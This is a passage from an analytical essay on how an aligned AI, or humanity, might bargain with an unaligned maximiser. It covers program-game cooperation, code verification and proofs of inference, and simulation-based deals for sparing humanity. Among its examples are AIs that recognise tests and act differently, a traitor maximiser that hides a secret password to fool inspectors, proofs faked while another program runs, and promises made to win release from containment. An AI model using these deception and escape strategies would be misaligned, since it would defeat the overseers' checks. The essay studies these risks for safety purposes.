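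In black-box testing, for example, an AI can observe only how the other program responds to a set of test inputs. The program could cooperate on all of them and defect on every other input without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters such cheating only if a program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test. They compare this to the problem of AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. The difficulty is severe for the bargain, because an AI that has taken control of the future has a great deal of evidence that it isn't in a test. Tests that don't reproduce this evidence can't show how the AI would act once it has control, which is the behaviour the bargain depends on.

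Seeing only part of the other program's code can have the same weakness, because one hidden line could bypass the visible part, even if the visible part is Howard's shared subroutine.

Cooperation depends more on which facts a signal reveals than on how much it reveals. Duclaux and colleagues measure how much with a transparency level from 0 to 1, the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's program that a signal removes. For example, 1,024 equally likely programs could form 512 pairs whose two members always take opposite actions. If each AI learns which pair the other's program belongs to, but not which member it is, it has nine of the ten bits it needs to identify the program. The transparency level is 0.9, but both AIs defect because neither can tell the other's program from the one that takes the opposite action.

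Suppose each AI learns only whether the other's program is one particular program, which cooperates if and only if it learns that its opponent is the same program. The transparency level is about 0.001, but if both AIs submit that program, both cooperate. If one switches to a different program, the other defects.

### Eight programs with blurred sight

To see how cooperation depends on transparency in a less contrived setting, Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment with eight programs and the standard payoffs. Four of the programs are DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector. The others test how the opponent treats simple programs:

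- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does against an unconditional cooperator.
- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does against a constant defector.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both of those programs.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with a constant defector. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with an unconditional cooperator or passes one further test.

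When all the code is visible, DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player has to submit it with probability at least one ninth. The unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot can also appear, but they can't sustain cooperation without DUPOC, because a constant defector exploits the unconditional cooperator and OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

The experiment blurred the programs' view of each other with two kinds of signal. The behavioural signal treats two programs as close if they act alike against most of the eight opponents. The syntactic signal treats them as close if few edits would turn the structure of one program's code into that of the other. In both cases, when the actual opponent is *j*, the belief gives program *l* a probability proportional to

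exp(−distance(*j*, *l*)/*T*).

A large *T* makes all eight programs almost equally likely, while a *T* near zero puts nearly all the probability on the actual program. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits.

The researchers tried 101 transparency levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with nine caution levels. For each combination they calculated the equilibria and ran the same kind of population simulation (replicator dynamics) as with fully visible code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium.

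| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and neither kind of signal is better in every case. The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The jump is expected because the programs follow an all-or-nothing rule, so their behaviour doesn't change until some belief crosses the caution level. At a caution level of 1, a program has to be certain, which requires full transparency because anything less leaves some probability that the other program always defects.

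Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, such as transparency between 0.34 and 0.37 at caution 0.9, the populations never settled. They cycled among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time.

The eight programs defect below the thresholds because their caution rule keeps them from using information they have, so I wouldn't read the thresholds as facts about how much AIs need to know. In this experiment, the most likely candidate is always the program that the opponent actually submitted, however blurred the belief. Different opponents therefore still produce different beliefs below the thresholds, so the theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't explain the defection there. A program that simply acted on the most likely candidate would be right about its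 opponent at any transparency above zero, and two such programs might cooperate where the eight defect.

The results also depend on the list of eight programs, on treating them as equally likely, and on the assumption that failure certificates don't fit within the proof limit. Whether they fit is still an open question. If they do, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but the single thresholds disappear. At the higher caution levels, cooperation is also possible at some low levels of transparency, but not at some of the levels in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps in general.

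### Knowing only how similar the programs are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that each see only a single number, which measures how differently the two make the decision they face. A mediator might supply this number, or the AIs might notice that they come from the same code base. The number concerns only this decision, so an aligned AI and a maximiser with opposite goals could count as similar.

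In their main example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes is no higher than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. The payoffs are the standard ones with 1 added to each, which doesn't change the incentives. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

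Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most one half. The gap is now *x*. That player's program cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, and the opponent's cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. With the standard payoffs, the player who switched earns

3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*,

which is less than the 2 it had before. Larger reductions do worse still. This fits the rule for occasional cheats, which requires the opponent to respond at least a third as often as the program defects. Here it responds half as often.

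These players are also in equilibrium if both choose a threshold of 0.5, so that each program cooperates half the time, or if both choose thresholds of zero or below, so that neither ever cooperates. The equilibria also depend on how the errors are distributed. If cooperation gives the other player only twice what the cooperator gives up, and the errors follow a bell curve, the thresholds in equilibrium must be equal and no higher than the most likely error, so even two identical programs cooperate at most half the time.

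Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a similarity signal can support essentially every outcome that fully visible code allows. The signal only needs to be 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and the programs punish if it is 1. This is CliqueBot's test, except that whoever produces the signal carries it out. The programs therefore don't need to read each other's code, but they depend on the signal being correct.

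More natural signals narrow the choice of equilibrium. Suppose that the game is symmetric and that each payoff is a sum of contributions from the two actions. Suppose also that the signal is symmetric, rates exact copies as most alike and meets one further technical condition. Then the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that isn't worse for both of them than another equilibrium, because a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other's program. This result doesn't determine the terms of cooperation between humanity and the maximiser, because they value shares of the universe differently and may have different chances of control.

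Finding these equilibria is harder than proving that they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, where full cooperation scores −1 for each player and full defection scores −5. When the networks took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended in full or nearly full defection, because rewarding similarity doesn't improve a network's score until its opponent does so too. The researchers then added an earlier stage that trained each network to do well against exact copies of itself and against random networks. With this added stage, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the added stage, but less after they trained against each other.

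*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) instead interprets similarity as the probability *b* that if one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. With the standard payoffs, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection expects 3(1 − *b*), so it keeps cooperating if *b* is at least one third. The threshold for *d* is the same when there is no false suspicion, but the argument for *b* is evidential. Under detection, the other program defects because of what it has observed, whereas *b* only makes one agent's choice evidence about the other's. Kundu and colleagues note that a causal decision theorist would defect whatever the value of *b*. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this dispute by analysing the designers' choice of which programs to submit, which is an ordinary causal decision.

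Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. With those payoffs, *b* would have to be at least one half. Six of the models always defected at a similarity score of 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

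The models were much worse at judging whether a score was meaningful. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told that the score came from comparing dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded such scores, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A score based on dice stays the same when the opponent replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, so every deviation is undetectable and the score can't support cooperation in equilibrium.

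## Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

Understanding the other AI's code perfectly doesn't help if it isn't the code that AI runs. Alice's aligned AI has little reason to worry about this, because the maximiser never ran and so never had a chance to tamper with its own code. But suppose both AIs exist, and the maximiser promises half the universe later in return for something it wants now, such as release from a secure computer. It can send the code of a program that would keep the promise while running one that wouldn't.

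### A promise of half the universe

Nate Soares discussed a similar offer in 2022, in which people rather than an aligned AI decide whether to release the maximiser. If they keep it locked up, it gets nothing. If they release it, it can take the whole universe, but it promises to give them half. People who can't really follow its code might think there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise. Releasing it would then give them a quarter of the universe on average, which may look better than what the next unaligned AI would leave them.

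Soares answers that people who reason like this would release a traitor just as readily as an honest maximiser, and the traitor ends up with twice as many paperclips. So a maximiser has no reason to be honest with them. They could not treat the 50% as fixed, because the maximiser's conduct depends on how well they can check it.

Let *h* be the chance that people release a maximiser that would pay, and *t* the chance that they release one that wouldn't. The honest maximiser expects *h*/2 of the universe and the traitor expects *t*, so honesty is the better policy only if

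*h* > 2*t*.

An inspection that passes 90% of honest maximisers must therefore pass fewer than 45% of traitors. Doing somewhat better than chance isn't enough, because if people release 60% of the honest maximisers and 40% of the traitors, treachery still brings more paperclips.

People need less evidence if they ask for less. If they ask for a fraction *s* of the universe, the condition becomes *h*(1 − *s*) > *t*, so with *s* at 10% the same inspection could pass up to 81% of traitors and still meet it. Soares considers a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. By this formula, a maximiser should give up that much even if its honesty made release more likely by only slightly more than one part in 10²⁴. He still expects it to refuse, because once free it could study what the people had actually looked at and become almost certain that they would have released it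 anyway. That much certainty takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses, which he thinks a superintelligence could gather.

The condition is stricter if the maximiser might be released even after a refusal. Soares finds it more realistic that some institution would let it out anyway, arguing that competitors are close behind. Suppose this happens with probability *c* after a refusal, and that the maximiser then owes nothing. The maximiser now does better by being honest only if *h*(½ − *c*) > *t*(1 − *c*). If *c* is one quarter, honest maximisers must pass the inspection more than three times as often as traitors. If *c* is one half or more, no inspection is good enough.

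Most of the obvious evidence does nothing to separate *h* from *t*. A traitor can talk reassuringly, behave well while locked up and display a decision procedure that looks cooperative. An honest maximiser wants people to be able to read it, since that is how it gets released, but a traitor has a stronger motive to seem readable because it stands to gain everything instead of half. To tell them apart, people would have to understand the AI well enough to predict its decisions long after its release and to rule out any hidden part that could override the promise.

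Soares illustrates the danger with a password. A maximiser with some control over its own design could leave a few parts of it obscure and put the word "potato" in one of them. It would then keep its bargains with any alien superintelligence that understands it well enough to find the word, and cheat everyone else, including people who understand most of the design and like what they see. For those people the password is an undetectable deviation, so the theorem in the previous section applies.

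They would also have to check what the AI means by its promise. Nobody can yet specify human values precisely enough that a maximiser couldn't misread them, so the AI could set aside half the universe for humanity and fill it with vaguely human-shaped piles of paperclips, which would be worthless.

Soares concludes that anyone who could verify all this could more easily build an aligned AI. For instance, they might offer the maximiser 0.1% of the universe in paperclips for the code of an AI they could see was aligned, and keep it switched off unless it produced that code. This is a strong objection to people who hope to bargain instead of solving alignment, but it is weaker between two AIs, because the aligned one already exists and lacks control of the maximiser's resources. The aligned AI might also be able to read a mind that people can't. But it needs *h* to exceed 2*t* just as people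 do, and the maximiser may be as good at hiding things as the aligned AI is at finding them.

### Building a third AI together

If neither AI can trust what the other says about its existing code, they could build a new program that both can inspect. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to corporations, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a company don't serve its owners. Dai thought AIs might be much better suited than corporations to merging, by which he meant something like creating a third AI to act for both.

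Later forum discussions filled in the steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint successor, using any means of communication.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
4. They shut down, and the successor pursues their combined goals.

Neither AI has to prove anything about its own code, because only the successor's conduct matters after the transfer. To discourage cheating during the transfer, the successor could be programmed to serve both AIs if both hand over their resources, and to turn against either one that holds back. If the AIs transfer 1% of their resources at a time, one that cheats gains only about 1% before the other stops.

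An AI could use the same technique to prove to another AI which code it runs, by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watches. Two AIs can therefore merge safely if and only if they can prove their code to each other.

Critics in these discussions replied that either AI could still cheat by secretly building a second successor that serves it alone, failing to shut down, or attacking while the other is busy with the construction. Defenders answered that a neutral site, where both sides have equally little control, is much easier to watch than a machine that one side has owned all along. That seems right, but watching the site doesn't reveal what either AI is doing elsewhere, so each still needs a fairly complete picture of the other's resources before it gives up its own.

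The design can also hide a trap. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious, and they succeed often enough to show that reading code carefully doesn't prove it is safe. If one AI is a much better programmer than the other, the weaker one should accept only a design simple enough that it can prove the relevant properties itself.

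Both AIs might also fear that showing their code would expose weaknesses to an enemy. Another proposal has each send a negotiator, a small program written to be easy to reason about, into a closed environment that reports only the agreement reached. The negotiators can play a program game with each other while the AIs' own code stays secret. But nothing forces either AI to keep the agreement afterwards. A traitor could send a sincere negotiator that knows nothing of its sender's plans. A joint successor avoids this problem because it holds the resources itself.

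### Code that an AI wrote itself

An AI can be sure of a program's code if it wrote the program and runs it in an environment it controls. The aligned AI could build an assistant it can trust this way, but the maximiser would get no assurance from this, since it saw neither the writing nor the environment. Both AIs would have to watch the assistant being built for both to trust it, which is the same arrangement as the joint successor.

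Even whoever writes a program may not know what it will do. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether any given program has a particular non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so an author can avoid the problem by writing only programs whose behaviour it can prove. This is a good reason to design a joint successor for verification from the start instead of adapting one of the existing AIs.

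### Evidence of which program ran

Existing technology can answer the narrower question of which program produced a given output. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the code it has loaded, using a secret key that ordinary software can't read. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the recipient then has to trust the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets through physical side effects. That may be reasonable between two companies that buy chips from the same supplier, but a maximiser that had stolen the manufacturer's keys, or made its own chips, could sign false statements about its code.

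One forum proposal uses timing instead of relying on the manufacturer. The first AI writes a program that unpacks itself in ten seconds on a known type of chip and then returns an authenticated message. If the message arrives in 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the chip would take 20, the program probably ran on a real chip. The test fails if the other AI has secretly built a faster simulator or put a back door in the chip. An AI has little reason to assume that it knows the best hardware a rival can make.

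Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the machine. The owner of a model publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. With each reply, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

Until recently this took too long to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate extrapolated from an earlier system's time per token (a token is a word or part of a word). For a reply of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights, preparing the commitments would take 23 days and generating the proof would take 18 more. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype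 for MoE models* (2026) reports that one graphics processor handles about 110 tokens per second. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for smaller models and longer texts.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| **Main model tested** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| **Longest text** | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| **Size of a proof** | about 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
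| **Time to check it** | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| **Cost compared with running the model** | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| **Keeps the weights secret** | yes | no |

The two overhead figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a third system, built by the start-up Attestable, which has a limit of about 16,000 tokens. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but hasn't published its code.

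A valid proof can cover less than a reader might expect. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the input text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but applies a looser standard that doesn't require each one to be the model's top choice. Sable's proof covers every token of the reply, as well as the random choices between tokens and the rule for stopping.

Both systems also prove statements about a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds continually. This difference can change the model's output. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of Maverick, and none matched that version's top choice at every token. Solberg found that Sable's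 version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top choice as the original at 86.3% of token positions.

Song's system works with ordinary floating-point models by checking random samples of the computation and allowing for rounding. In its default setting, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation or the tokens break the rules. Song chose this tolerance to catch companies that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and it may work well for that, but it does not protect against a maximiser that needs to falsify only one decision.

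### What the program will do next

A proof of this kind shows that a particular program gave a particular output for a particular input. Two AIs negotiating over the future need to know what the program will do with an input that doesn't exist yet, and whether it will still be making the decisions then.

Song states that the proof shows the prover has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine did the work. A maximiser could therefore use a cooperative model to answer every question, attach valid proofs, and leave a different program in control of its factories.

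Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. This would stop a company, or an AI, from swapping models after a test, but a model that can recognise tests could still behave differently during them.

Proofs of inference could be more useful if the program's output were itself the decision. The AIs might agree in advance on the exact input each program will receive, namely the two commitments and the terms of the deal. Each could then prove that its program returns "share" on that input, without revealing its code. This is close to a program game, but something outside the programs has to divide the resources when they return "share", and neither AI can be allowed to change its decision later. Two rival AIs with no authority above them would need a joint successor, or equipment that both control, to carry out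 the division and make it final.

### Why weights are not source code

The theorems about FairBot and DUPOC assume that a program's source code allows a reasonably short proof about its behaviour. A neural network's weights, together with the software that runs them, define a program, so the theorems could in principle apply to neural networks, but the practical difficulties are severe.

One problem is that the weights and the prompt don't fully determine the output. As Solberg explains, floating-point results vary with the software routine, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions. These differences can change a token, which can alter everything after it. For others to prove things about it, an AI would have to fix every rounding step, as Sable does, and run the version with those steps fixed.

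The length of the proof is a greater obstacle. Even with the arithmetic fixed, Sable proves an output by accounting for every step of the computation. The record for one text of 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion numbers, and the proof covers only that input. A FairBot facing a maximiser would need a proof that the maximiser shares in every history it might encounter after taking control. There are too many histories to check one by one, so the proof would have to rely on some general property of the network, which may not exist.

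CliqueBot's test, by contrast, works on weights. Two copies of a model can recognise each other by comparing fingerprints, if each knows that the other actually runs the model it claims to run. An aligned AI and a separately trained maximiser have different weights, so the test doesn't help them.

Interpretability research studies what the parts of a network compute. For example, researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to a concept, then alter them to see whether the output changes as expected. Such findings could widen the gap between *h* and *t*, which may be enough for a modest demand. But they cover only the parts researchers have understood and the inputs they have tried, and a traitor that could choose its own design would put its password outside those.

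Formal verification gives stronger guarantees about much simpler things. FlashProve comes with Lean proofs that its protocol is sound and that a slow reference program for checking proofs accepts only what the theorem covers. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all describe the same system. Song's 28 Lean modules likewise cover the proof system and the program that checks its proofs. None of these proofs is about what the model itself will decide. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean to prove how programs treat each other, but those programs were tiny.

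These results favour giving control of the shared resources to a small program written so that its properties can be proved. The large networks could negotiate the program's terms and then have no further say.

### An AI that rewrites itself

Soares's maximiser would keep its side of the deal only after it had finished expanding and started turning its resources into paperclips. By then it might have replaced its code many times. Any new version would have a new fingerprint, so the other side could detect the change as long as it could still demand proofs. But detecting the change would be of little use if the other side had already handed over everything and could not retaliate.

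A proof that the maximiser will pay therefore has to treat rewriting its own code as a possible action, and show that every later version pays too. A maximiser that reasons causally would want to drop the promise once it is free. An updateless maximiser with a policy of paying would neither refuse nor rewrite itself to avoid payment, since rewriting is another way of refusing. The other side would have to verify the maximiser's decision theory as well as its promise.

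Löb's theorem causes a further problem if the maximiser may adopt a new version only when it can prove that the new version will honour the deal. If the new version acts on whatever it can prove in the same formal system, the natural argument for trusting it is that everything the system proves is true. The old version can't prove that about its own system. It can prove it about a weaker system, but then each version has to reason in a weaker system than the one before.

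A fixed restriction avoids some of this. If the code bars every version of the maximiser from touching a certain region of space, the proof doesn't depend on how well later versions reason. But it does depend on no hidden part being able to remove the restriction, so the maximiser's whole design has to be open to inspection.

The joint successor has an advantage here because humanity's share is part of its goal rather than an obligation it would rather avoid. An AI that rewrites itself to serve its present goals better has no reason to remove half of them. If the two sides got its goals right when they built it, it would protect humanity's share through later changes for the same reason it would protect the paperclips.

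## Unknown partners in other branches of history

Alice kept both files, so her aligned AI could study the exact program that would have run on tails. A real project would have no such file, because people who build an aligned AI won't know which unaligned AI would have taken over if they had failed. An unaligned AI that takes over also has no copy of the aligned AI that people failed to build. Each side has to guess which AI its partner is before it can work out what the partner would do.

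Several writers have proposed deals for this situation. In most of them, the winners on humanity's side are people with an aligned AI to help them, and they want to bargain for the survival of the people in branches where an unaligned AI took over.

### A rogue AI that can't tell where it is

Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal concerns an AI whose only goal is to calculate some number C to 400 decimal places. In 2040 it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone. Nelson suggested making a public promise in 2007 about what people will do if a friendly AI arrives in 2040 instead. They will later ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. They will switch the copy off before it has calculated C if it sets out to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it rewrites itself to be friendly.

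The real rogue AI has read the internet, so it knows about the promise. It can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy ten years later, and it may spare humanity in case it is the copy.

One forum member objected that the AI could alter itself so that it no longer understood such threats, and do so before it looked at the outside world. Another worked out when that would pay. Suppose the AI finishes its calculation with probability *x* if it spares the Earth and *y* if it consumes it, and gives a probability *n* to not being in a simulation. If it ignores the threat, it succeeds only when it is not simulated, so its chance is *n*·*y*. If it complies, its chance is *x* in either case. It should therefore ignore the threat only if

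*n*·*y* > *x*.

With *x* at 95% and *y* at 99%, the AI should comply if it thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that it is simulated. This assumes that people would carry out the promise even against an AI that had made itself unresponsive to it. Otherwise, an AI could protect itself by becoming unresponsive.

In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion about a human villain. He argued that Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred when faced with copies of himself whose treatment depends on what they do, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this result.

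Nelson's example works because a finished calculation is just as good inside a simulation as outside. A paperclip maximiser might not count simulated paperclips, and would then have nothing to gain or lose in a simulation unless somebody rewarded it outside. Nelson (2012), in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might have a policy of ignoring or punishing anything it regards as coercion. It might value resources linearly and find that it would lose more from even a tiny change of plan than people would give it in return. People might also lose interest in the promise once they were safe.

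His solution to not knowing which AI to address was what he called the Open Promise. People commit to asking a future friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then keeping that promise as if they had made it, so nobody has to know today what the rogue AI would want. This may take no more than about one part in 100,000 of their resources.

### Releasing those who would release others

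In 2018 Paul Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot paper, described a test for unknown partners. People would run a simulated Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. He called the strategy implausible. It makes sense only if the simulated civilisation is less likely than ours to destroy itself, which Christiano thought it would be. Its members would live in computers, so ecological disaster couldn't kill them, and they would think fast enough to keep up with any AI they built.

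Handing the future to an unknown simulated civilisation is less reckless if its simulators first watch how it behaves. They can release it only if it would itself give a simulated civilisation control rather than risk extinction. A civilisation with this policy gives up its own universe in some cases, and in others another civilisation may release it.

A commenter pointed out that a civilisation that would hand control to anyone is no better a choice than a random one, because a random one may end up with control. The candidate has to apply the same test to its own candidates, who must apply it to theirs. The commenter suggested something like CliqueBot: a group of civilisations that are easy to recognise, often solve alignment, and mostly pass control to each other when they fail.

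Computing power also limits the test. Simulating a civilisation that runs its own simulations requires computing those simulations too, so they must be smaller than the one the civilisation lives in. People would therefore have to predict how their candidates would behave with a full-sized simulation, which they can't run. Christiano replied that they could fake the results of the inner simulation, rerun the scene under many conditions and even ask the inhabitants for help interpreting it. They could then release the civilisation with a probability equal to their estimate that it would do the same. The commenter still doubted that anyone could predict aliens so well, and thought doing so might be as hard as alignment.

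### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applies the same kind of test to unaligned AIs. If humanity succeeds at alignment and settles a large part of the universe, he wants it to spend a small fraction of its resources as follows:

1. It simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI, well enough to deceive an AI that has only just become able to take over.
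2. When an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the people outside watch what it does.
3. To pass, the AI must prevent rival AIs, leave the humans alive and free, and change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will harm them for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. An AI that passes gets ten real planets. One that fails gets at most a server to run on.

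An unaligned AI that takes over in reality can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it gives probability *q* to being simulated, it gains an average of 10*q* planets and loses an average of 1 − *q* by sparing humanity. It does better by doing so if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%, and it can still take the rest of the universe.

Matolcsi hopes for much more from an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, since such an AI would gain little from controlling a universe. In a simulation, people would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to an aligned successor, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the Earth, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed people needlessly.

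Despite the title, he says there is no trick. Surviving humans give up more planets than they save, and he accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants the most good lives in total. He would still make the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

Readers disagreed about whether the simulations matter. Soares argued that an AI that cares about the real world judges a policy only by how many planets it brings. To such an AI, a million simulations that each yield ten planets are worth no more than one that yields ten million. An AI that cares about its own experiences, counted across all its copies, might regard the creation of copies as a threat and refuse to respond.

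Matolcsi agreed that the number of simulations makes no difference to an ideal updateless maximiser, but he doubted that the first AI to take over would be one. It might reason causally, for instance. A causal reasoner that thinks it may be simulated has a reason to spare people, because doing so could get it rewarded. The simulations therefore extend the deal to AIs that would refuse to pay Omega the $100.

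### One planet is not half the universe

Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory won't lead an unaligned AI to give people nice things, and much of his argument concerned deals for half the universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that deals that large weren't in dispute. He accepted Soares's reasons for doubting that an AI would hand over a large share, but thought it fairly likely that an AI would use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to fulfill the wishes of people already alive.

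The strength of Soares's objection about transaction costs depends on the size of the request. He asked why survivors would give up half their universe to paperclips in exchange for half a universe of human fun in another branch, when they could have the same amount of fun by keeping what they held. Any transaction cost would make the trade a loss. This is correct for people who value resources linearly, as the conditions for gains from trade imply. But survivors may value a planet with everyone on it far more than ten empty ones at the edge of their territory. Soares allowed that they might give up some stars so that people in many other branches could each have an asteroid, if the costs were low enough, though he was doubtful.

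The AI's largest loss from sparing the Earth may come from delay. The fastest way to launch probes could be to turn the whole Earth into factories, and an AI that spares it might have to start elsewhere. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe passes out of reach each year. If expanding aliens are also approaching, and the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, he estimates that a one-year delay would lose the AI no more than one part in 100 million. That loss is tiny but still far larger than the loss of a planet, since even a whole star system is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe.

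An AI's willingness to spare people after a takeover also doesn't protect them during it. Matolcsi concedes that an AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning, since the planets it would forfeit are worth little compared with the universe. Greenblatt likewise thought that an AI willing to spend a small share of its resources on humans could still kill hundreds of millions of them in the conflict.

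### Too many goals to pay

Soares's next objection was that survivors don't know which AIs to trade with. He wrote that humanity might survive in 1% of branches, while a paperclip maximiser takes over another 1%, an AI that makes giant gold obelisks takes over another 1%, and so on through all the other things an AI might want. If survivors divided the resources they offered among every possible goal, each would get almost nothing.

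Matolcsi proposes that the survivors in each branch choose one goal at random. They would simulate how people come to build unaligned AIs, estimate how often each goal arises, and use a quantum lottery to select one with probability proportional to its estimated frequency. Different surviving branches would then draw different goals, and of the AIs' goals, each branch would further only the one it drew.

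To see why this works, let *p* be the fraction of branches in which humanity survives, and let *a* be the fraction of unaligned AIs that have a particular goal. An AI with that goal controls (1 − *p*)·*a* of all branches and gives up a share *r* in each. Survivors draw its goal in *p*·*a* of all branches and pay a share *g* in each. The AI gains if

*p*·*a*·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*a*·*r*.

The rarity of the goal, *a*, cancels because it appears on both sides of the inequality. If only one unaligned AI in 2¹⁰⁰ has a particular goal, that goal gets resources in only one surviving branch in 2¹⁰⁰, but AIs with that goal also have very few branches in which to spare anyone. This leaves *p*·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*r*, the condition for Alice's maximiser. If *p* is 0.1, the AI needs more than 9*r* in return for *r*. A commenter who put the chance of success at 10% reached nearly the same ratio, ten planets of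 paperclips for each planet with humans.

The cancellation requires survivors to draw each goal as often as it occurs. Let *m* be how often they draw a goal, divided by how often it occurs. The condition becomes

*p*·*m*·*g* > (1 − *p*)·*r*.

If survivors draw a goal half as often as they should, *m* is 0.5 and an AI with that goal needs more than 18*r*. If they draw it a tenth as often, it needs more than 90*r*. Survivors can't make *m* high for every goal, because drawing one goal too often means drawing others too rarely. But they can raise *g* to allow for errors. Since each branch rewards only one AI, what they give up by raising *g* doesn't grow with the number of goals.

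Survivors will refuse to advance some goals at all, so *m* is zero for those goals. An AI trained on human data may want something specific and horrible done to people or other sentient beings. Matolcsi would offer such an AI a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox hunting might get thirty planets with robot foxes that feel nothing, instead of ten with real foxes. He admits that no acceptable compromise may exist with some AIs.

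Soares doubted that survivors could come anywhere near the right frequencies. He compared them to somebody studying a box whose gas began compressed in one corner. Almost none of the particle arrangements that look plausible now would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Survivors might likewise imagine a vast number of plausible civilisations that never existed in any branch, and waste nearly all their payments on them. He suggested that their uncertainty could exceed what physics requires by 50 coin tosses, or even 1,000. *m* would be about 10⁻¹⁵ at 50, and no payment could be large enough at 1,000.

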